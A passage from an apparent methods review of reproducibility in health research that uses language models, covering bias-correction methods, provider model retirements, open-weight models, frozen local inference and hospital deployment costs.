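| 200 human labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

With the January 2024 labels, standard prediction-powered inference is less precise than using only the 200 human labels. The tuned method avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. With this method, a worse version of the model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

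Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regression. If people check one interview in five, the method multiplies each error they find by five to account for errors in the interviews they didn't check. The regression then uses these adjusted values instead of the raw labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 tasks. The method requires accurate human labels and access to all the documents at the start.

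These corrections can make a study miss more real effects. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels left a false-positive rate of 30–38%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method lowered that rate substantially but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, at about 20%. In the table, the tuned method always beats human labels alone, but the formulas assume large samples and the best possible weight for the model's labels, which researchers have to estimate in practice. Some of the datasets in the tests were also so small that 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the texts.

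Poor labels add little precision, even with a good correction. When Xie and colleagues used chart reviews for about 15% of their cancer patients, their version of prediction-powered inference produced estimates close to those from reviewing every patient's chart. But for autoimmune disease, the confidence interval was only 6% narrower than with the 15% sample alone.

A random sample may also contain too few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a study of job postings in which a model missed 55% of the relevant ones, and these misses caused all the bias. A random check of 250 postings would find only about 18 of these misses. In the interview study, a random sample of 200 would include about three of the 17 events that the April 2025 version missed. Researchers can check more records from the groups where they expect important errors, as long as they weight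 the results to account for the uneven sampling.

None of these methods works for researchers who buy data that a company has already extracted from medical records, because they usually receive accuracy scores but not the human-checked sample. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, shows that two extraction systems with identical accuracy scores can bias a survival analysis by different amounts. He proposes that companies also report a calibration slope, the average change in the true value for each one-unit change in the extracted value. To correct a hazard ratio from a single-variable analysis, researchers divide its logarithm by this slope. If the slope is 0.8, a hazard ratio of 1.5 becomes about 1.66. The correction is approximate, works least well for yes-or-no variables and assumes that the extraction errors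 are unrelated to the outcome. A company that switches to a new extraction model would have to measure the slope again.

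## What happens when a provider retires a model

Researchers need the original model to rerun a study, although they can correct an event rate with only the saved labels and a human-checked sample. They can use a closed model only while its provider serves it. Providers publish retirement dates in advance, but several recent models were available for little longer than a medical paper can take to be published.

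### From release to shutdown

OpenAI and Anthropic describe a model's life cycle in similar terms. An active model has no fixed end date. A deprecated model still works, but the provider has set a retirement date and recommends a replacement. After that date, requests to the model fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for most models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require the company to act faster. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice.

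The table counts each model's time in service from the date of its snapshot.

| Model | Snapshot | Notice | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | June 2023 | April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) | August 2024 | October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 16 months |
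| GPT-5 | August 2025 | June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

Medical papers can take almost as long to appear. Baskaran and colleagues finished testing GPT-4 on UK exam questions in December 2024 and published in 2026. Effraimidis and colleagues ran their second round of thyroid cases in March 2025 and also published in 2026. If a team had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day of its release and taken a year to publish, readers would have had about two months to repeat the test.

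OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown planned for 23 October 2026. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) listed gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 among the models OpenAI had switched off. GPT-5's shutdown date has not moved. In mid-November OpenAI still gave it as 11 December, as did Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026).

These dates already affect studies described earlier. Nobody can now repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-4 snapshots on OpenAI's API, because OpenAI closed the March 2023 snapshot in March 2026 and the June 2023 one in October. In 2026, Matsumoto and colleagues published their predictions made with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for patients with bleeding in the brain. Neither model will be on OpenAI's API after 14 January 2027.

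OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Its schedule gives no reason. A user complained in a thread on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

Models disappear from the chat page sooner than from the API. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, only four months after the date of its API snapshot. GPT-5.1 will remain available through the API until April 2027, so researchers have over a year longer to rerun a study that used it there.

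Other companies that sell the same models may retire them on different dates. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own schedule for Anthropic's models. A user replying to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support site explained that Azure also retires GPT-4o separately from ChatGPT. A model retired from one service may therefore still be available on another, though with different filters or serving software.

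When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it, which customers have trained further on their own data. A hospital that had fine-tuned GPT-4 on its notes would have lost that version in October too.

### Redirected requests and early closures

Requests to a retired model may return an error, which at least stops the researcher's script. Some providers instead redirect the requests to another model, as Together AI did with Mistral. According to Digital Matters, Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. A study still running on that date could end up with labels from two models under one name.

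Google Cloud states that requests for a retired model typically return an error, but Google does not handle every retirement the same way, so researchers have to check what their particular service does.

Access can also end before the published date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, several users reported errors from a model that was supposed to run until at least 16 October 2026. Another thread, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, describes a model closed only to new users. Both threads are users' reports. Closing a model to new customers would be a particular problem for reproducibility because an independent team could not rerun the analysis, even if the original team still could.

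### How many medical papers are affected

Wolfrath and colleagues estimated the scale of the problem using PubMed papers published since January 2022. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model" and "generative AI", and excluded reviews, editorials and letters. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts, then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 models named most often, mainly on the providers' pages.

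The 5,242 papers contained 8,931 mentions of models, counting each model once per paper. Commercial API models accounted for 77.7% of mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no visible versions. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of mentions, so its retirement schedule affects most of this literature.

In 3,715 mentions (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell within two years of publication. In 256 (2.9%), the paper appeared after the provider had retired the model. The second figure understates the problem because most of the commercial models were still running when the search ended, so no paper in the sample could have appeared after their retirement. Of the 898 mentions of models that had already been retired, 28.5% were in papers published after the retirement, when no one could rerun the work.

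Of the 172 papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out after Anthropic retired the model in October 2025. On average, the 172 papers appeared 98 days before retirement, about 13 months into the 16 months the model was available. Papers naming GPT-3 appeared on average 37 days after OpenAI withdrew its older completion models in January 2024.

The 41.6% figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their retirement dates, none had been announced for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so the roughly 1,440 mentions of these models did not count toward the figure. Both models are now due to retire in January 2027. Including all of those mentions would raise the share to about 58%, although the true figure is lower because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two-year window. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted the model names with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, one of the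 snapshots being retired from OpenAI's API. They used it through Azure, where the retirement date may differ.

The method has other limits. Some papers name the exact version only in the main text, which the researchers did not search. They also left out papers that gave only a generic name such as "ChatGPT", even though those are among the hardest to reproduce. They assigned every mention of "GPT-4" the retirement date of 23 October 2026, although the March 2023 snapshot was retired seven months earlier. Extraction errors probably made the counts too low, since 83.3% of the errors in the human-checked sample were models that GPT-4o had missed.

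The paper also contains some small inconsistencies, though none changes the overall picture. The abstract gives 61,077 abstracts and a search ending in March 2026, while the main text gives 65,955 and July. The number of papers naming GPT-5 is 182 in one place and 170 in another. It is unclear whether the 41.6% includes the 256 mentions of models that had already been retired, because the abstract includes them but the table of models lists them separately. If they need to be added, the share is 44.5%.

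### An attempt to rerun published studies

Once a provider retires a model, studies that used it can no longer be rerun, but a rerun may fail even before then. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 85 articles they examined, 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete, and they could run only five. They repeated four of the five 30 times each and the most expensive one 15 times, then checked whether the published results fell within the range of the reruns.

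None of the five studies reproduced in full, though two mostly did. The largest gap was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates code between programming languages. The study reported a 79.9% success rate for Python programs, but the reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%. It had not named a GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one.

Another study proposed a way of adding information to prompts so that a model would summarise code better. By the time of the rerun, OpenAI had retired the model behind most of the study's results. On GPT-3.5, which was still available, the method did worse than the simpler baseline for two of the three programming languages tested, contradicting the original conclusion for those two.

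Retired models caused problems in at least four of the 18 studies, or five according to the paper's table. Missing files and unspecified software versions were each more common. Of all 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data. The team had to repair or reconstruct parts of the studies it ran, so it cannot tell how much of each discrepancy came from the model. The results are stronger evidence of poor documentation than of harm from retirement.

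Much of this probably applies to medicine, where researchers depend on the same OpenAI models. Missing data may be an even greater obstacle there, because privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing clinical notes. But public exam questions sent through an API are much easier to rerun than a program that depends on dozens of software packages. Medical retests such as the UK exam study also avoid most of the problems that stopped Angermeir and colleagues, because the original team had its own questions and prompts.

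Researchers can no longer repeat their reruns on OpenAI's API, because the reruns used gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which OpenAI retired in October 2026, six months after the paper appeared at a conference.

### Withdrawal without notice

Providers can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) identifies as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, Tech Policy Press reported, it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Lawfare described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

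About two weeks later, the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article.

Probably few health studies depended on models that new, and the interruption lasted only 19 days. But users got no notice, and nobody could know at the time how long the interruption would last. If the interview group had labelled 500 of its 1,000 transcripts by 12 June, it would have had to wait or finish with a different model. Switching would have been especially risky if the first 500 patients all came from one trial arm.

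The order could have divided researchers by nationality if Anthropic had been able to enforce it as written. An American team could then have published a result that a team in Europe could not rerun, and foreign staff in American laboratories would have lost access too.

### What researchers can do without the original model

After a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer test whether a differently worded prompt would have changed its labels. They can reanalyse its outputs only if someone kept them. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's community forum asked for archived answers from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and the thread had no replies by mid-November. Prompts can also be lost. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its reusable prompts and its Evals testing tool for 30 November 2026, so researchers who had stored prompts or tests only on its platform had to copy them elsewhere before then.

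Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a newer model. For a claim about patients, this may be more useful than an exact rerun, which would repeat the original model's errors. If a newer model with different weaknesses finds the same event rate in the same interviews, those errors are less likely to explain the result.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. If the group saved each label, it can find the interviews where the two models differ and have people read them. If it saved only the event rate, nobody can tell which patients account for the difference. Readers could treat old results as a minimum if newer models were always better, but Angermeir and colleagues reject this assumption, citing the code translation and code summary studies. Their repairs weaken that evidence, but the Swedish medical benchmark also supports their view, since the later release of Claude 3.5 scored lower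 on emergency medicine.

Results from a successor model cannot confirm or refute a published exam score for GPT-4. A review that tracks progress over several years still depends on that score, though it may matter little to doctors choosing a model today.

A provider's recommended replacement can also change within months. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Two teams that followed its advice three months apart would have used different models. They might also be unable to keep the original settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, so requests through that version cannot set it even for older Claude models.

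Researchers can compare the old and new models directly while both are still running. After the provider announces a retirement, they have about two months to do this with Anthropic's models and usually six months with OpenAI's.

### Whether preserved models will be available

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keeping the models available. It says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. It acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies and hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

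Anthropic has so far made an exception for Claude 3 Opus. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, left it on the chat page for paying users and offers API access on request, which it intends to grant liberally. Wolfrath and colleagues count the model as retired, but researchers may still be able to repeat the work in some of the 70 papers that named it. Anthropic has not committed to keeping every model available in this way.

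In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that practical access to old models was still missing. OpenAI customers can, in some cases, arrange dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. They have to contact the sales team, and OpenAI gives no price, so this may suit a large hospital system better than a small research group.

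A researcher with access to preserved weights may still get different answers if the provider has since changed the serving software, hardware or safety filter.

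## What running an open model locally fixes, leaves unsolved and requires

Researchers who download an open-weight model can keep using it after its developer stops offering it. They also take over work that a provider would otherwise do, such as buying the hardware and maintaining the serving software. A local model's answers can still change if the hardware or software changes, so researchers have to preserve both along with the weights.

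### The argument for open models

The political scientist Arthur Spirling made an early version of the argument for open models. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he warned that companies might change their training data and business models at any time, and urged researchers to develop open models together. The article gives the example of BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face built with over 1,000 volunteer researchers. In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) then asked researchers who choose a closed model to explain why.

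*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) calls on psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. The journal Psychological Science goes further in its call for papers for a special issue on language models, which requires authors to make their entire pipeline reproducible and so rules out commercial black boxes in the technical workflow. In medicine, *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open* argues that open models give developers of medical tools control over the safety and quality of the underlying model.

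*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives the most detailed version of the argument and divides it into three problems. One, the versioning problem, is that providers can retire a model or change it without changing its name. Another, the credit assignment problem, is that researchers can't tell whether an answer came from the language model or from another part of the product, such as a hidden prompt or web search. For example, a system with a built-in calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model does alone.

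The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns text but not its internal calculations or the full set of probabilities behind its answer. This matters in diagnosis, where a doctor may want to know how close in probability the second most likely disease was to the first. Asking the model for a percentage is a poor substitute because the percentage it writes may not match the probability it computed.

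The table shows which problems researchers would have to solve before using a closed model for each purpose. The health examples are illustrations.

| Research aim | Example in health | Problems to solve with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | A model suggests a diagnosis that doctors had missed | None |
| Produce a solution that people can check | A model writes code for an analysis | None |
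| Evaluate a model | Its score on a licensing exam | Versioning |
| Compare models | Which of two models extracts tumour stage better | Versioning and credit assignment |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Whether extra medical training made it more cautious | All three |
| Explain its behaviour from its internal calculations | How it processes the word "denies" | Impossible |

Open weights are enough for every aim except, in some cases, the last, which may also require the training data or code.

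The paper concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for the last four aims. That seems too strong for an evaluation of a dated snapshot, since Chauvin and colleagues found no sign of change in OpenAI's snapshots during months of hourly checks. The stronger versioning concern is that a provider can retire a snapshot, which researchers avoid by downloading an open model's weights. A downloaded copy would also keep working under an order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026.

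The three problems concern claims about models, but many health studies use a model to learn about patients. In the interview study, versioning still matters because another team may want to rerun the labelling. Credit assignment hardly matters, because the event rate is the same whether a label came from the language model or from a filter, provided people have checked a sample. Restricted information matters more, because token probabilities would help the group find uncertain labels.

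### Freezing a local model

To freeze a model, researchers save everything that affects its answers, starting with the weights. A developer can replace the files in an online repository without changing the model's name, so researchers should download a specific revision and record its source and date. They should then calculate a checksum, or hash, for each file using a standard method such as SHA-256. Changing a single digit in a file produces a completely different checksum, so two hospitals whose files have the same checksums can be confident that they have the same weights.

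The tokenizer and the chat template usually come as files alongside the weights. A chat template combines the instructions and the user's message into one text, with markers showing where each begins. If an update changes the template, the model receives different tokens even though the researchers typed the same prompt. Some templates also insert the current date, which the researchers should replace with a fixed one.

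Next, the group chooses a numerical precision. Several people may publish quantised versions of the same model, made in different ways, so "the 4-bit version" doesn't identify one file. Researchers should save both the original weights and the quantised file they used, with its own checksum.

Research groups also need the exact versions of the inference engine and the software libraries it depends on. A container packages these together. Groups should save their own code too, because the same library can offer several ways to run a model. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights through two functions of one library with random sampling turned off. The replies began identically but later diverged, and some ended with a different answer.

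A container can't hold the graphics card or its driver, so researchers have to record those separately. They should also record the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards.

The settings include temperature, seed, maximum length and any required output format. Researchers should set each one explicitly, because defaults can differ between engines and versions. The maximum length is easy to overlook. When D'Amario and colleagues gave a model called Diabetica-o1 91 exam questions, 34 of its replies broke off before the end, and 45 did with a slightly different prompt.

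Finally, the group archives all of this and runs the frozen system on a fixed set of test transcripts. If the group saves the answers, it can repeat the test after moving to a new machine and compare the results. Invented transcripts would work best because the group could share them with other teams.

Storing a model costs little compared with running it. At 8-bit precision, a model with 235 billion weights takes up about 235 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. The licence determines whether a team may share its copy with another team. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* lists MIT and Apache 2.0 as typical licences, and both allow redistribution. Meta's Llama models have their own licence with additional conditions.

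### Deterministic modes and their cost

Even in a frozen system, the number of requests that a server processes together can alter the rounding. Some inference engines offer a deterministic mode that prevents these batch effects. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes SGLang's mode, which builds on Thinking Machines' software and appeared in September 2025.

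Normally, SGLang cuts long texts into pieces to fill the available space, so where it cuts one text can depend on the length of the text before it. The position of the cut affects how the processor groups its additions. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at fixed intervals. With an interval of 2,048 tokens, it divides a 6,000-token transcript into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens, regardless of what else the server is processing.

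LMSYS tested deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with 50 trials for each type of prompt. Every prompt produced only one output, whereas one type of prompt had produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode. Users can also send a seed with each request, which makes the answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero. This is useful for models that work poorly at temperature zero. Qwen's developers, for example, advise against that setting when Qwen3 reasons before answering.

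In most of the tests, deterministic mode took 25–45% longer. The slowdown averaged 34% for the two faster of three software options, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version, which ran on the vLLM engine. vLLM has since added a similar mode. For research, the delay usually matters little, because an hour-long labelling job would take about 80 minutes.

When LMSYS introduced the mode, it didn't work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or on more than two graphics cards. This excluded many of the largest open-weight models. Thinking Machines got its 1,000 identical replies from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, so the limits were not inherent in the method.

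A research group can avoid most batch effects without a special mode by sending one transcript at a time to a machine that nobody else is using. It should also turn off caching, which reuses calculations from earlier prompts and which LMSYS identifies as another source of variation. The job will take longer, but that may not matter for 1,000 one-word labels.

### Changes of machine and changes of prompt

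Deterministic serving makes answers repeatable on one machine, but another team's machine may still give different ones. D'Amario and colleagues tested this with small medical models and five-option questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormone disorders. They ran four models on two computers, using the same weights, prompt and settings, with sampling turned off. One computer had an Nvidia L40S card with CUDA 11.8, and the other had an RTX 5090 with CUDA 12.8.

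The team also tried two small changes to the prompt on the first computer. One reworded it slightly, and the other removed the letters A to E from the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy with the original prompt | Same answer on the other computer | Same answer after rewording | Same answer without letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35% | 60% | 64% | 48% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 33% | 63% | 52% | 48% |
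| Diabetica-7B | 30% | 75% | 70% | 51% |
| Meditron3-8B | 33% | 45% | No usable output | 35% |

Moving to the other computer changed 25–55% of the answers, but accuracy changed by at most 4.4 percentage points, or four questions. None of these models would come close to meeting a requirement like the interview group's, which allowed at most 2% of labels to differ.

These figures are probably near the worst case. The models explained their reasoning at length, so a small rounding difference early on could grow as the text went on. They also scored only 30–35% on questions where guessing would give 20%, which suggests that the top options were often almost equally likely. Some replies contradicted themselves or chose several options, and three reviewers without medical training had to classify them. The team had planned to use GPT-4o for this but found it too inconsistent. A capable model that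 gives a one-word label should change its answer less often, but researchers need to measure this on their own task.

The computers differed in both graphics card and CUDA version, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. A team that wants to reproduce a frozen model's labels closely should try to match both.

Sensitivity to prompt wording doesn't affect a rerun, because researchers can reuse the same prompt. But if a small change in phrasing would have given different labels, the finding may depend on an arbitrary choice. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B had the same accuracy with two wordings of a prompt, even though 36% of its answers changed. Running the model locally makes it easier to test several prompts on a sample with human labels, because the model stays fixed throughout.

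Random sampling also affects local models. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs on 25 of the 91 questions at a temperature of 0.3, and on only 14 at a temperature of 1.

### Unknown training data

Most open-weight models are released without their training data, so researchers often cannot check whether a high exam score reflects questions the model has already seen. This matters less for the interview study, because private transcripts are unlikely to be in the training data.

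Researchers can check whether a fully open model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built MeditronFO, a set of medical models for which they released the data, code and weights. They started with about 600,000 training examples and removed 4,197 that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. These were only 0.7% of the data, but they included 2,856 questions from a single test, MedMCQA. A model trained on those questions could have scored well on them by memorising the answers.

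Publishing the data makes an audit possible, but someone still has to do it. A clinician who checked 60 examples from an early version of MeditronFO's training data rejected one in six, and the team changed its process to prevent the kinds of errors found. The team also had two language models look for problems in a larger sample, but they caught only three of six factual errors and one of four invented statements.

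Even MeditronFO depends partly on data that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the training answers and many of the questions, and OpenAI has released that model's weights but not its training data. Researchers can read every answer the MeditronFO models learned from, but they can't trace what led gpt-oss-120b to write it. The best fully open model also scored about nine percentage points below Google's open-weight MedGemma-27B on average, so complete openness currently means some loss of accuracy.

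### How a frozen model ages

A frozen model doesn't learn about drugs, diseases or guidelines that appeared after its training. How much this matters depends on the task. The way people describe a hospital stay changes slowly, so an old model may classify interviews well for years, but a model that recommends cancer treatment could be out of date within months.

An old model may also be worse than newer ones. BLOOM is still available to download, but the two models built on it did worst in D'Amario and colleagues' study. MedFound-7B answered only 4% of the questions correctly with the original prompt, largely because it rarely chose an option. The other, ClinicalGPT-base-zh, did no better than guessing.

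Researchers can give a frozen model newer information through retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use a guideline that wasn't in its training data. But as Sugihara and colleagues point out, an outdated or inaccurate collection can lead to wrong answers, for instance when the model assigns codes to diagnoses. For a rerun, researchers also need the documents as they were on the day of the original analysis, because updating the collection can change a study's results just as updating the model can.

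The way hospitals record information also changes. *Making shiny objects illuminating* notes that differences in data entry, coding and documentation can make models less accurate over time. For example, if a hospital introduces a new discharge form, a frozen model may miss events it used to find. Researchers who keep using the same model therefore need to recheck its sensitivity and specificity on recent records.

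### Local copies and rented open models

Researchers can use an open model without owning the hardware. They can rent a server and install their own copy of the weights, or pay a company that already serves the model through an API.

| Arrangement | Who controls the copy of the weights in use | What happens if the company stops the service | Where patients' text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine | The researchers | Not applicable | It stays in the institution |
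| Rented server with the researchers' copy | The researchers | They can move the copy to another server | To the rented server |
| Open model through a company's API | The company | They can run the published weights elsewhere | To the company |
| Closed model through an API | The provider | They may be unable to rerun the study | To the provider |

The audits described earlier found that some companies serving open models altered a model or replaced it with another under the same name. This contradicts the claim in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that such companies resolve the versioning problem. Renting an open model is still safer for reproducibility than renting a closed one, because researchers can compare the company's answers with those from the published weights and switch to their own copy if the service ends.

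Running their own copy of an open model on a rented server is often a good compromise for researchers. They can keep the weights and most of the software unchanged, though the cloud company still chooses the hardware, and they don't have to buy an expensive machine for a single study. For research on how models work, the US National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart give free access to the internal calculations of widely used open-weight models.

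Some health systems run software in a private cloud account instead. Alberta Health Services in Canada used its existing account with the cloud company Snowflake to run a tool that drafts clinical notes. According to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, all recordings and text stayed in the health system's secure environment. The deployed tool was a closed-source version developed alongside the open one, so other researchers could inspect Berta's published code but not the exact program Alberta's doctors used.

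### Hardware and two hospital deployments

The graphics card's memory largely determines which models a hospital can run. A model needs at least enough memory to hold its weights, which take two bytes each at 16-bit precision, one at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. The table compares this minimum with the hardware used in several studies, including *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, which looked at liver surgery.

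| Model | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Graphics cards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB | Eight H200s (Brussels); four H100s (liver study) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 180 GB | 90 GB | 45 GB | One H100 (Magdeburg) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | One A100 (liver study) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | One L40S (D'Amario and colleagues) |

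An H100 in these systems has 80 GB of memory, and an H200 has 141 GB. The server also needs memory for the text it is processing. The Magdeburg model would not have fitted on its card even at 8 bits, so it was probably quantised further. The article about it doesn't give the precision, which another team would need to reproduce the model's answers.

The Brussels system belongs to Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe building an assistant into the hospital's record system, using Qwen3-235B on vLLM. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it in just over five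 months. They mostly used it to search or summarise records.

These figures show that a hospital can run a large open-weight model for routine use, but not that the model saved time or improved care, which Griot and colleagues deliberately didn't measure. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers during the wider rollout, so the hospital can't rely on complaints to detect a decline in quality.

The server cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues acknowledge is too much for most hospitals. It could handle about two requests per second, enough to process an average day's 127 messages in about a minute, although some messages required more than one request. The hospital also uses the server for clinical coding, training models and other research. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller system would cost less than $50,000 for a hospital that only wants to run a model.

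*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany. It had 322 registered users and ran Llama 3.2 90B on a single H100. The server drew about 0.9 kilowatts even when idle, which would add up to about 7,900 kilowatt-hours a year.

Grünig and colleagues estimate that their system cost about €150 per million tokens, compared with €10–15 for output from a commercial cloud model. They assumed it would produce 25.3 tokens per second for 12 hours every working day over two years, which implies a total cost of roughly €80,000. The estimate leaves out maintenance, upgrades and security patches, so the true cost was higher.

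But the cost per token depends heavily on the model's size and how many requests the server handles together. LMSYS got about 1,250 tokens per second from one H100, even in deterministic mode, by running 16 requests at once on a model with 8 billion weights. If the Magdeburg server could match that speed around the clock, the same €80,000 would come to about €3 per million tokens. Grünig and colleagues' view that local hosting will always cost more than the cloud therefore seems too pessimistic for small models, although few hospital servers are busy all day.

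For a single study, the price per token may hardly matter. If each of the 1,000 interviews were 3,000 tokens long, labelling them would cost about €450 at Magdeburg's rate. Commercial providers charge less for input than for output, so the same job would cost roughly €6–15 in the cloud. The main obstacle is having to buy a server before the study starts, unless the hospital already owns one or the group rents one.

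A group with only one task may not need a large model. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* points out that small models trained for a single task can be kept at a fixed version and run on consumer hardware. Such models need labelled examples for training, but health researchers often have to label some records anyway to check a model's accuracy.

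### Staff, upkeep and security

Local hosting also takes staff time. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that cloud services involve less operational work, while local hosting gives more control over data and infrastructure. In Brussels, doctors, lawyers and cybersecurity staff helped set the rules for the assistant. The hospital also notified Belgium's medicines agency that it was using an in-house medical device. A research group that only labels old records, without influencing anyone's care, would probably face fewer requirements.

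The Brussels team still updates its model. It first tests each new version on a set of medical exam questions and on tasks of its own. Selected physicians then try it in their daily work before the hospital accepts or rejects it. The team also records which version is in use, so it can trace each answer to the model that produced it. Updating this way is sensible for patient care, but a two-year study that used the assistant could still contain labels from several models. To avoid this, researchers would need to run their own copy of the old version or ask the hospital to keep it available.

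The Brussels system adds the current date, the user's name and role, and information from the patient's record to each prompt. Two doctors who ask the same question about the same patient on different days therefore send the model different prompts. To reproduce an answer, researchers would need the complete prompt, not just the question the doctor typed.

Security updates can also conflict with freezing the system. A server that handles patient records needs patches, but a new driver or engine version can change the model's answers. Researchers can keep the frozen system in storage and start it only for reruns, or run it on a machine with no internet connection. If they have to install a patch during a study, they can run the test transcripts before and after and compare the answers.

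### Privacy as a separate motive

Many hospitals choose local models to protect patients' data, and any gain in reproducibility is a side effect. Grünig and colleagues accept the higher cost of their system to keep control over sensitive data and avoid depending on outside companies. The liver surgery researchers ran their open-weight models locally to comply with data protection rules, though they also valued control over the settings.

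Protecting privacy and making results reproducible can require different things. A secure cloud contract like Shyr and colleagues' protects patients' records but doesn't guarantee continued access to the model. A hospital that updates its local model every few months also protects privacy, but may not be able to reproduce last year's results. For a test based on public exam questions, privacy hardly matters, but researchers still need to know which model answered them.

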